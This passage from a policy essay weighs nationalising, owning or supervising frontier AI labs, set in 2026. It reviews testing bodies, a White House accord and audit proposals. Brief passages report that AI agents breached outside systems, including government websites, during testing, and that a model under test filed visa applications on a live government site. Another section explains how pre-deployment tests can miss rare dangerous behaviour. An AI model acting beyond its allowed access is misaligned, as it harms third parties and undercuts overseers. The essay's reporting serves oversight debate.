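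By late November Trump was talking about a federal stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that he hadn't raised the idea with the company and that his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, opposed it. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the 5% stake in OpenAI as something Altman had discussed, so that proposal seems to have remained an idea.

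### When the regulator owns shares

DeHaven compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Such a government might regulate leniently, and the seriousness of that risk depends on what its officials take into account.

The made-up lab described earlier could spend $100 million on a three-month delay and avoid an expected $500 million of damage. A government with half the shares would lose $50 million from the delay, but if it also counted the damage to its citizens, it would still order the delay, unlike the private lab. Public ownership could therefore improve the decision in principle, but officials would see the fund's loss straight away, while the disaster might never happen. Annual payments could make officials more reluctant to delay, because voters notice a smaller cheque.

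Kalash would keep the state passive by placing the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The fund would have few or no votes, and any board members would be independent trustees with a narrow financial role. The company would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no special treatment in government purchasing and no promise of a bailout.

Sanders's bill keeps the votes but restricts the commissioners who cast them. Commissioners couldn't own shares in AI companies or have worked for one in the previous two years, and couldn't take a job with one for five years after leaving. They would publish their votes every quarter. The bill would also forbid them from coordinating competing companies, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this if the government's representatives at every company had the same goals. American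 law already bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors.

Neither remedy fully resolves conflicts of interest at the top of government. CBS News reports that Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently.

Kalash's fund would be safer than Sanders's, but it couldn't slow a lab down. It would bring in money, but a government can raise money from AI without owning shares. The US government already takes a cut of some AI chip sales to China. One advantage of shares over a profits tax is that they can rise in value while a company is still reporting losses. For preventing dangerous releases, a law that lets the government block them would be better than ownership, because it would also cover companies in which the government owns no shares.

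### Turning companies into national laboratories

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the United States to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them. They doubt the labs can stay profitable. New models are expensive to train and go out of date within months, customers are learning to use them less, and free rivals are only a few months behind. But the labs' staff and products might still be very valuable to the public.

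One proposal for public ownership would split each AI company in two. A public body resembling a national laboratory would do the research, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres and charge regulated prices. The models could be open, free of advertising and trained only on licensed data. A single public programme could also avoid the duplicate training runs that competing labs pay for.

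This would give the state far more control over technical direction than a shareholding would. It might produce no income, since the plan applies only to companies that investors no longer want, and the state would take on their costs. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. A government would have to honour, renegotiate or escape such contracts, and it might owe the owners compensation.

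The argument has an internal tension. If the best models are close to interchangeable and free ones are nearly as good, the public would lose less if OpenAI failed and have less reason to rescue it. Schneier and Sanders can answer that free models from companies or from China aren't under democratic control. That is a reason to build a public model, but buying two failed companies may not be the cheapest way to get one.

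Their plan to bring pay in line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave is also a problem, because they regard those employees as much of what makes the labs worth saving. The national-laboratory model doesn't require civil-service pay, because a contractor employs the staff at laboratories such as Oak Ridge.

Investors haven't rejected the labs so far. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, and its shares closed the first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). OpenAI has yet to list, and The Korea Times notes that investors worry about whether returns will justify the industry's spending. The proposal is a contingency plan for a crash, and nobody had reason to use it in late 2026.

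### Sharing the work between countries

A single government might not want to pay for a frontier laboratory, or other countries might not trust it to run one. Supporters of an international laboratory often propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. European countries built CERN together because large particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one university or small country.

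The comparison with a particle accelerator holds for cost but not for security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that rival states can share an accelerator because its results have little military use. Frontier AI has a great deal of military use, and a partner could steal the model. He considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

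Belfield's alternative is a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and Western companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, a private company builds the aircraft, and allies get technology, contracts and early access according to what they pay. The partners would begin with a pilot, increase their investment if it worked, and eventually merge the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

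He compares this partnership with private projects and a purely national one, and ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an arms race and resistance to misuse. He ranks the national project first only for security, and private projects first only for feasibility, where the partnership comes last. These rankings are his own judgements, and they rely heavily on the idea that several democracies would check one another. Those checks might not work if the United States controlled the chips and paid most of the costs.

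Belfield also expected frontier training to become too expensive for almost any company. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion around its listing, including a private share sale, so the largest labs can still find a lot of money on their own. Guaranteed access may now be the better reason for allies to join. A contractual right to use a shared model would give an ally some protection against an order like the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June, if Washington honored the contract.

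## The case that national security will bring the labs under state control

While advocates of public AI recommend what governments should do, other writers predict that national security concerns will lead governments to take control of frontier AI regardless of what anyone recommends. Some of these writers welcome this and others dread it, so it helps to separate the prediction from the recommendation.

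### Who expects it and who wants it

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction. In June 2024, after losing his job as a researcher at OpenAI, he published a 165-page essay called Situational Awareness. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he wrote that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Although he calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", he is also recommending the project, since he calls it the only sane option and thinks an early start would be better than a late one.

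The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), but it did not predict one. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the Defense Production Act, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

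Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, envisaged something milder than the takeover suggested by the comparison with the Manhattan Project. He said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. The idea seems to have lost prominence since. The Commission's 2025 list of recommendations began with a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

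*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for deeper government involvement on security grounds. It claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab and that the stakes are too high to let this continue.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, accept much of the prediction but reject the recommendation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they expect governments to get more involved as AI becomes militarily and economically important, and they have seen no credible account of how today's light-touch approach could last. But they think a US national project would carry a high risk of war, losing control of AI and locking in a bad regime. They prefer an international agreement that could halt dangerous development.

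### The argument in three steps

The prediction rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI becomes decisive for cyber operations, weapons or intelligence.
2. No state lets a private company withhold such a capability, or guard it badly.
3. Control therefore passes to the state.

On the first step, Aschenbrenner expects AI much smarter than people to make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so a lead of a few months might decide a war. He gives two main reasons for the second step. One is the chain of command. A democracy wouldn't let a company's chief executive decide how to use nuclear weapons, and he thinks superintelligent AI will be at least as powerful. The other is that he doubts any company could keep its model weights safe alone once China makes stealing them its top intelligence priority. The labs would need government vetting of staff, constant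 monitoring, secure workplaces and physical protection for their data centres.

He doesn't expect officials to anticipate this. He compares it to the Covid pandemic, which American leaders dismissed in February 2020. Within weeks they had shut down the country and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. A government's inaction today is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in an emergency.

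The third step is vague, because "control" could mean many things. Aschenbrenner says his project needn't involve literal nationalisation. He expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a harsher route that also wouldn't change who owns the companies. The president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to direct the supply of compute. If the government's project took all the chips, nobody else could train a frontier model.

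### Aschenbrenner's dates

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared the essay's forecasts with events up to May 2026. Most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on track. For example, Aschenbrenner foresaw that models would improve by computing for longer before they answer, and that electricity would limit data centre construction. His political forecasts did much worse. The table extends the comparison to early December 2026.

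| Forecast | His date | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives frightening demonstrations, such as hacking critical systems | Before the project starts | Largely came true |
| Washington turns sombre and debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026 or 2027 | Alarm grew, but mostly led to calls for restraint |
| The leading labs merge, more or less voluntarily | By 2027 or 2028 | No merger |
| Congress spends trillions on chips and power | By 2027 or 2028 | No such spending |
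| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | By 2027 or 2028 | No coalition |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | Between late 2026 and 2028 | No move |

Most of Aschenbrenner's predictions still have up to two years to come true, but some policy has gone the other way. He wanted the United States to keep its AI advantage out of China's reach. Dubach notes that in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell some advanced chips to China in return for a 25% cut. In November 2025 Trump had launched the Genesis Mission in language that recalled the Manhattan Project, but it put the Energy Department's laboratories to work on AI for science and left the private labs separate.

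The alarm in Washington did arrive roughly when expected. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which companies disclosed that their AI agents had breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax", then signed a voluntary safety accord with AI executives. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

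In one exit poll from the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, which gave lawmakers more reason to act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals that range from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. Many of the politicians who now take AI seriously want to slow it down or limit it, whereas Aschenbrenner assumed that once Washington took AI seriously, it would want to build the most powerful system first.

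### Soft nationalisation

A rival prediction, also from 2024, is that the state will gain control gradually, without ever needing a single national project. In this theory of soft nationalisation, the government uses whichever powers address its immediate security concern, takes stronger measures if those fail, and resorts to full ownership only if nothing else works.

The theory lists 13 sets of policy levers, which fall into four groups:

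- **Management:** the government monitors a lab, takes part in running it, or joins its research to public projects.
- **Operations:** it limits what a lab may train, whom it may serve, how customers may use its models, and how much compute it gets.
- **Security:** it vets staff, classifies research, requires cybersecurity measures, or orders a lab to contain a dangerous model.
- **Finance:** it buys shares, regulates profits or imposes special taxes.

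A government can apply each lever weakly or strongly. Monitoring could mean an occasional report or an official who works inside the lab. A government worried about foreign access could restrict whom a lab can serve and tighten its cybersecurity while leaving its consumer products alone.

The case against full consolidation is mostly practical. The Manhattan Project built an industry almost from scratch, whereas frontier AI already has tens of thousands of workers and more than a trillion dollars of private money behind it. Google's AI lab is closely integrated with the rest of the company, so it would be hard to take over on its own. Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion even in 2024, so buying it outright would have been close to impossible. American politicians have also favoured private competition for decades, and the companies could resist strongly through legal and political channels.

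These obstacles matter most while officials regard AI as an important but fairly normal industry. A government that believed superintelligence was months away might accept the cost and legal trouble, as governments do in wartime. The better reason to doubt full nationalisation is that it might add little. If the government could already decide who used a model and how the lab protected it, owning the lab would mainly mean taking on its profits, staff problems and debts.

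Events in 2026 fit this theory better than they fit a single project. The June order against Anthropic restricted customers, the new testing agreements were a form of monitoring, and the proposed stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would be financial levers. But the theory is also easier to confirm, because almost any new government measure counts as a lever. It would count against the theory if Washington left the labs alone for years or went straight to a takeover.

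### Stages of control

The Cairo Review offers a more specific version, in which the US government's control over labs grows in three stages. In the first, visibility, labs must report to the government on their models, large compute clusters, security and accidents. In the second, conditional permission, officials gain a say over some training runs and releases, who may use a model, and whether a lab may publish its weights. In the third, operational integration, labs develop classified models in secure facilities, and the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if all this fails or there is a crisis.

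The United States hasn't followed that order very closely. Federal visibility still depends largely on voluntary cooperation, though some AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access. The government has already used conditional permission once, when it restricted Fable 5. There are also signs of operational integration, as Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks. Because the government has tried some of the later measures without first securing visibility, it may have to make decisions about models it doesn't know enough about.

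The Cairo Review describes the most likely result as an arrangement like the defence industry's, with private ownership, security clearances, compulsory reporting and priority for the government in a crisis. It lists four triggers that could move Washington to operational integration or beyond.

### Have the triggers occurred?

One trigger for state control could be a model crossing a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer considers a general release unsafe. This happened for hacking in 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations that look after critical software, because it could help attackers find flaws. The Cairo Review calls Mythos an early version of this trigger, but doesn't claim that any model has crossed the other thresholds.

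**Loss of visibility.** Officials might learn too late about a large training run, a jump in capability or a release, or be unable to evaluate it themselves. This has partly happened. Public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud division, which hosts Anthropic's models, told officials about the possible flaw in Fable 5, and the breaches that Lau and colleagues describe became public because the labs disclosed them. These cases show how much officials depend on companies for information, but none involved a major training run that the government missed. This trigger is hard to check because the public might not know about a run that the government missed completely.

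**Military dependence.** If frontier models became central to military or intelligence work, the state would demand guaranteed access and the right to override a company's objections. The models are probably already becoming central to cyber operations. Reports in early June said that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, months after Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models. If the reports are right, the agency found the model hard to do without. There is less evidence of dependence in targeting, logistics or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's willingness to break with Anthropic also suggests that it didn't consider any one lab indispensable.

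The Cairo Review gives three examples of a geopolitical shock that could bring the labs under state control: a Chinese breakthrough, a major loophole that gives China access to compute abroad, and evidence that a rival has integrated frontier models into its military in a threatening way. The loophole most clearly matches reported events. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that Chinese companies used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to supply China with restricted chips.

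The evidence for a Chinese breakthrough is mixed. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) said they performed near the frontier, but found that much of their apparent progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. In mid-2026, the Cairo Review saw no evidence that Chinese labs were deeply involved with the armed forces. The Review's judgement may need revising, because the committee's November report includes an annex on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force.

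By December, therefore, at least two of the triggers had occurred and the other two had partly occurred, but Washington still hadn't taken over a lab. The Commerce Department responded to the compute loophole with a new rule against remote access, and members of Congress pushed for tighter limits on chip exports. The House committee recommended an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, better tracking of where companies use the Chinese ones, and penalties for extracting capabilities. These measures all target China or the companies that buy from it. A security shock can evidently make a government more active without making it seek control of a lab.

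### Is the capability decisive?

The evidence so far shows that frontier AI is very useful to intelligence agencies, but the argument needs more than that, because states buy many useful things from companies without taking them over. Taking over a lab would be more attractive if the lab had something no rival could match. If Chinese models are close behind and anyone can download them, seizing Anthropic would give Washington better AI, but its rivals would still have something similar. The gap could widen, particularly if AI systems start to speed up their own development, and that would make the first step of the argument much stronger.

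The idea of a race to AGI is also questionable. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. If Chan (2026) is right, the Chinese government was not in the race that the Commission's programme was meant to win. The government could still adopt that goal, or Chinese companies that want AGI could reach it themselves.

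### Access without ownership

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects to the second step on historical grounds. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet the government is only a customer for most of these, and often not the largest. It didn't need to nationalise those industries to keep its secrets or its technological lead.

Aschenbrenner would object that superintelligence would be more like a nuclear weapon than like steel. But a state can control even advanced weapons without owning the companies that make them. Boeing belongs to its shareholders, but the government sets the terms on which it buys military aircraft, keeps the most sensitive ones for itself, and lets the company sell civilian jets. A similar arrangement for AI could guarantee the military access and forbid a lab from cutting it off in a crisis. It could also bring government security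 into the lab, which would address Aschenbrenner's worry about theft without changing who owns the lab.

The Pentagon has a great deal of influence over a defence contractor that makes stealth fighters, because it decides whether anyone may buy them, but it is a small customer for AI. Anthropic's defence contract was worth $200 million, according to Dubach, while Lichtenberg puts the company's annualised revenue at nearly $47 billion in May 2026. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full amount in one year, that would be less than half a percent of revenue. A government that wants a lab to obey it as a contractor does would need legal powers or far larger contracts.

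The other difference is that a fighter and an airliner are separate products, while a single AI model can serve both a spy agency and a law firm. The government can't reserve the model's dangerous capabilities for itself by buying them. It would have to restrict the whole model, as it did in June, or rely on the lab to sell the public a version with reliable safeguards.

Nuclear weapons show where contracting might not be enough. Aschenbrenner points out in a footnote that American companies make parts for warheads but may never possess a finished one. A frontier model's weights are the finished product. If officials came to see the weights as they see a warhead, they might insist that the government hold them, even if a private company had trained the model and still employed the researchers. The government would then have much more than guaranteed access, and it could do this without buying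 any shares in the company.

### What politicians and executives say

Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. He had been telling other technology executives for six months that nationalization would happen. But the reasons Lichtenberg reports had little to do with national security. Karp thought companies were provoking the public by crediting AI for mass layoffs, some of which had other causes. Public anger might lead to higher taxes or public shareholdings rather than a military project. Karp was also partly urging his peers to behave better.

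Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, went further in a draft bill that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review sensibly describes this as early contingency planning. A few years ago, it would have been surprising for a conservative senator to put the word "nationalization" in a bill. But a draft bill and an executive's warning are weak evidence of what a president would do, and Trump has rejected the idea.

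## The case for supervising private labs, and whether agencies are equipped to do it

People who distrust the labs but don't want the state to own or run them usually ask for supervision. They argue that a government doesn't need to build frontier AI as long as it knows enough to test the models, question the people who make them and stop a release that looks too dangerous. Most governments already treat new aircraft this way. Companies design and build them, and a public agency decides whether they may carry passengers.

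Supervision deals with harm to outsiders more directly than a public shareholding does. The hypothetical lab described earlier had a financial reason to skip its safety work. A supervisor could order that work without owning shares in the lab or running it, and the company could still refuse the government on other matters.

Supervision is also cheap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the US testing unit, CAISI, could do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan for $84 million a year. Even low estimates of the cost of building a single leading AI system are several times that.

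### Learning from the company you supervise

A supervisor gets most of its information from the companies it supervises. The Institute for Progress says briefings to policymakers are rare and tend to be vague and sanitised. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos to selected organisations, the federal agency that helps defend power grids and other critical infrastructure against hackers still couldn't use it.

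A lab can mislead officials without lying to them. It can show them only the tests that went well, hand over a model too late for a thorough check, or describe a worrying result as a quirk of the test. An agency can catch some of this if it has its own testers; otherwise it has to decide how far to trust the company.

Most of the people who understand frontier models work for the labs or used to. The AI Security Institute, the British testing body, says its chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's governance team and its senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, also came from OpenAI. These people know where to look for problems, but they may also share the labs' assumptions or hope to work for a lab again.

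Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. This can happen without bribery, because officials who spend their days with a company's engineers, and rely on them to explain the technology, can start to see every problem as the company sees it. Alfred Kahn described something similar at the commissions that regulated prices and routes.

An agency can also lose its independence to politicians. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of the US unit. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's past job would have been a fair concern when he judged Anthropic's models, but barring anyone who has worked for a lab would exclude many of the best candidates. Such conflicts are easier to manage case by case, for example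 by having someone else sign off on the former employer's results.

### How a pre-deployment test works

A pre-deployment test usually starts with a voluntary agreement, because neither the American nor the British agency can compel a company to provide a model. The company gives the testers access, typically over a secure connection so that the weights stay on its own servers. The testers usually also need a version with reduced safeguards, because a model that refuses to write malicious software may still be capable of writing it.

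The agency then decides what to look for. AISI studies how strong a model's safeguards are and whether the model can help with cyberattacks, copy itself, manipulate people or conduct AI research on its own. Tests involving weapons are hard to design outside government because a realistic one may draw on secret knowledge. OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that no company can replicate the federal government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

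Testing a model takes much more work than asking it a list of questions. A model's performance depends on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Poor scaffolding can make a dangerous model look harmless, so testers try several set-ups. They also read the model's written reasoning, which can run to hundreds of pages, to see whether it solved a problem by skill or by trying every possible answer, and whether it failed because the question was faulty. A successful attack proves that the model can do at least that much, but testers can't conclude from a failed attack that the model is incapable, because they may only have run out of time.

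Rare behaviour is particularly hard to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000, and each run is independent. The chance of missing the behaviour in *n* runs is 0.999 to the power *n*. Testers would have a 74% chance of missing it in 300 runs, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If customers used the model a million times a day, it would behave dangerously about 1,000 times a day.

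The testers report their findings to the company, which can fix the problems before launch. Some findings then appear in the system card, a document that a lab publishes alongside a new model. Transformer reports that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that the American unit found. This suggests that AISI does more useful work, but the American unit may have found flaws that the companies chose not to publish.

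A lab normally decides whether to release its own model. AISI can warn the lab and brief ministers, but it can't block a release. CAISI can't either, though other parts of the Commerce Department can restrict a model, as the department did in June.

### CAISSI, AISI and the EU AI Office

CAISSI lost leaders and influence over most of 2026. The director who replaced Burns resigned after a few months, and by November the head of CAISSI's parent institute was also serving as its acting director, according to the Associated Press. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

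The White House also took a closer interest in running the unit. In October the Singapore broadcaster CNA carried a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The stated reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the unit's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

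Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others think that access to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. Transformer's account of the June decision gives some support to the second view, since the unit's evaluations seem to have mattered little when it was far from the people deciding. But being close to the president is much more dangerous for a tester that no longer publishes its results. American safety officials publish the results of car crash tests, so anyone can see if a manufacturer the government favours does badly. Some details of AI tests have to stay secret because they would help attackers, but a summary of what the testers tried and how serious the problems were usually wouldn't help them.

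Figures for CAISI's budget differ mostly because some include a loan. Congress gave the unit $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million spread over two years, bringing the 2026 total to about $15 million. AISI has £66 million a year, roughly eight times the American budget without the loan and six times the budget with it.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a fully equipped CAISSI would spend $24.6 million a year on developing tests and standards, $13.7 million on monitoring AI progress and running the tests, $10.2 million on sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million on bringing experts into government. The rest would pay for support staff, overheads, contractors and computing, with computing accounting for only about $6 million. At the think tank's figure of $350,000 per employee, including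 overheads, the total implies a staff of about 185.

The total is very close to AISI's budget, but the Institute for Progress used AISI's staffing as one of its benchmarks, so the match isn't independent confirmation. The institute also estimated that a smaller version of CAISI would cost $26 million. This version could run basic tests for the main risks but would have little capacity to work with industry or other governments. The president requested about the same amount for CAISI in his 2027 budget, $27 million. His officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos showed how good AI had become at hacking.

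Congress has been slower to offer money. In June, a House committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would raise the unit's funding to $20 million, the most House rules allowed, and write its duties into law. The legal mandate might matter more than the money, because it would make the unit harder for an administration to sideline.

AISI has over 100 technical staff and more than three times as many people as CAISSI. The British government has given it priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It has no power to regulate, so it depends on persuasion, which it seems to be good at. It works with the national cyber-security agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. This influence would be fragile if a lab stopped cooperating. The most important labs are American, and Britain has little leverage over them beyond its market and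 its relations with Washington.

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest legal position. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model for testing, and tell a company to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Based on Anthropic's annualised revenue of $47 billion in May, the maximum would be about $1.4 billion.

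| | CAISSI | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million a year, plus a loan | £66 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | The Commission can require it |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can order a model off the EU market |
| After a bad result | Warns the company and officials; not publishing since June | Warns the company and ministers; some findings reach system cards | The Commission can demand changes and impose fines |

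These European powers have limits. The Act doesn't make companies wait for approval, so a lab can release a model before answering regulators' questions about it. Its rules target models on the European market, so they may not cover one that a lab uses only internally. The Commission may appoint outside experts to test models, which eases a shortage of technical staff, but it still needs people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. If the Office tried to withdraw a leading American model, it would also face angry customers in Europe and probably a trade dispute with Washington.

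### Voluntary access and an informal veto

The NSA director decides, after consulting others, which models President Trump's voluntary June order covers, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). CAISI's existing agreements are with the Commerce Department, so two agencies now have a role in testing models before release.

Some people in the industry wanted the government to have a model for only 14 days. The cancelled May draft set 90 days, and the signed order set 30. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, explains that the 30 days come before the company gives the model to other "trusted partners", such as organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure. The government can therefore see a model before both those partners and the public.

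The order explicitly states that it is not meant to create a mandatory licensing or approval system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But ten days later the administration restricted two Anthropic models, and it also delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. A lab releasing a powerful model in the United States now has to worry about something very like a licence, without the published standards, deadlines and appeals that a licensing law would normally provide. Companies can't plan around this, and it doesn't reliably protect the public, because a well-connected company might persuade officials to approve its model.

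The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and takes steps to stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
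4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called these commitments "morally binding", but nothing in the Accord is legally binding. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. Six companies are taking part: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form their internal teams by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date.

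These dates make the Accord easier to check than most voluntary promises, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. It will be much harder to tell whether the auditor is any good. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), however, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, writes that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will require the industry to work with the government.

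Trump established the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The Hindustan Times reports that its subjects include standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. Its members include the vice president and the defence secretary, and David Sacks takes part from outside government. Its senior members can get agencies to cooperate, but they would still need CAISSI or a similar body to tell them what a model can do.

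Clayton's first priority is a system for reporting incidents. According to MeriTalk (2026), he wants the public to see the government as "the cop on the beat", and the Force is considering whether to make reporting mandatory. Officials now often depend on the companies to tell them about incidents. In October, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live government website.

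The Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). This is an awkward choice for Anthropic, because Michael's department had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. A lab will report its mistakes more readily to an agency that is neither its customer nor its opponent in court.

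Democrats in Congress object that the Force has no law behind it. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. The same criticism applies to the June order and the Accord. A new president could abandon all three in a day, and a lab that disliked them could stop taking part.

### Auditors and independent testers

A government that can't hire enough experts could license private auditors and require labs to use them. Transformer reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would do this, though labs wouldn't have to follow the auditors' advice. California has already passed two laws on outside assessment of AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of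 AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

Auditors who depend on the labs for work have a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. The small number of labs makes this worse. An accountant who loses one client can find others among thousands of companies, but an AI auditor that worked for all six companies in the Accord would lose a sixth of its clients by upsetting one. Even a nonprofit that charged nothing would need the labs to give it access.

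In November a panel of experts convened by Newsom suggested that state officials, rather than the labs, might assign auditors. The panel also wanted the state to license auditors and revoke the licences of any that lacked independence or skill, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Auditors assigned by the state would face much less pressure to be lenient, because a lab couldn't replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one. Any law that relies on private audits should have the state assign the auditors.

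The panel's other proposals would give California more information and power. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees, who can tell a regulator things that a company wouldn't. The state could order an emergency shutdown if a lab refused to contain a dangerous system. In early December these were still recommendations, which the legislature would have to turn into law.

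Even with private auditors, governments need skilled officials to decide which auditors to license, notice when their tests become outdated, and act on what they find. An agency that knew very little about AI would have to judge auditors by their paperwork. But a small expert agency that supervised several auditors might work well, and it would be easier to staff than one that ran every test itself.

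### Evaluators inside the labs

Another proposal is to put evaluators inside the labs, where they could see models long before release. They could also talk to the engineers, read the results of tests that went badly, and find out what the company was using internally. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of this.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would make labs obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has revised, would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organisations for testing. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before internal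 use as well as before release.

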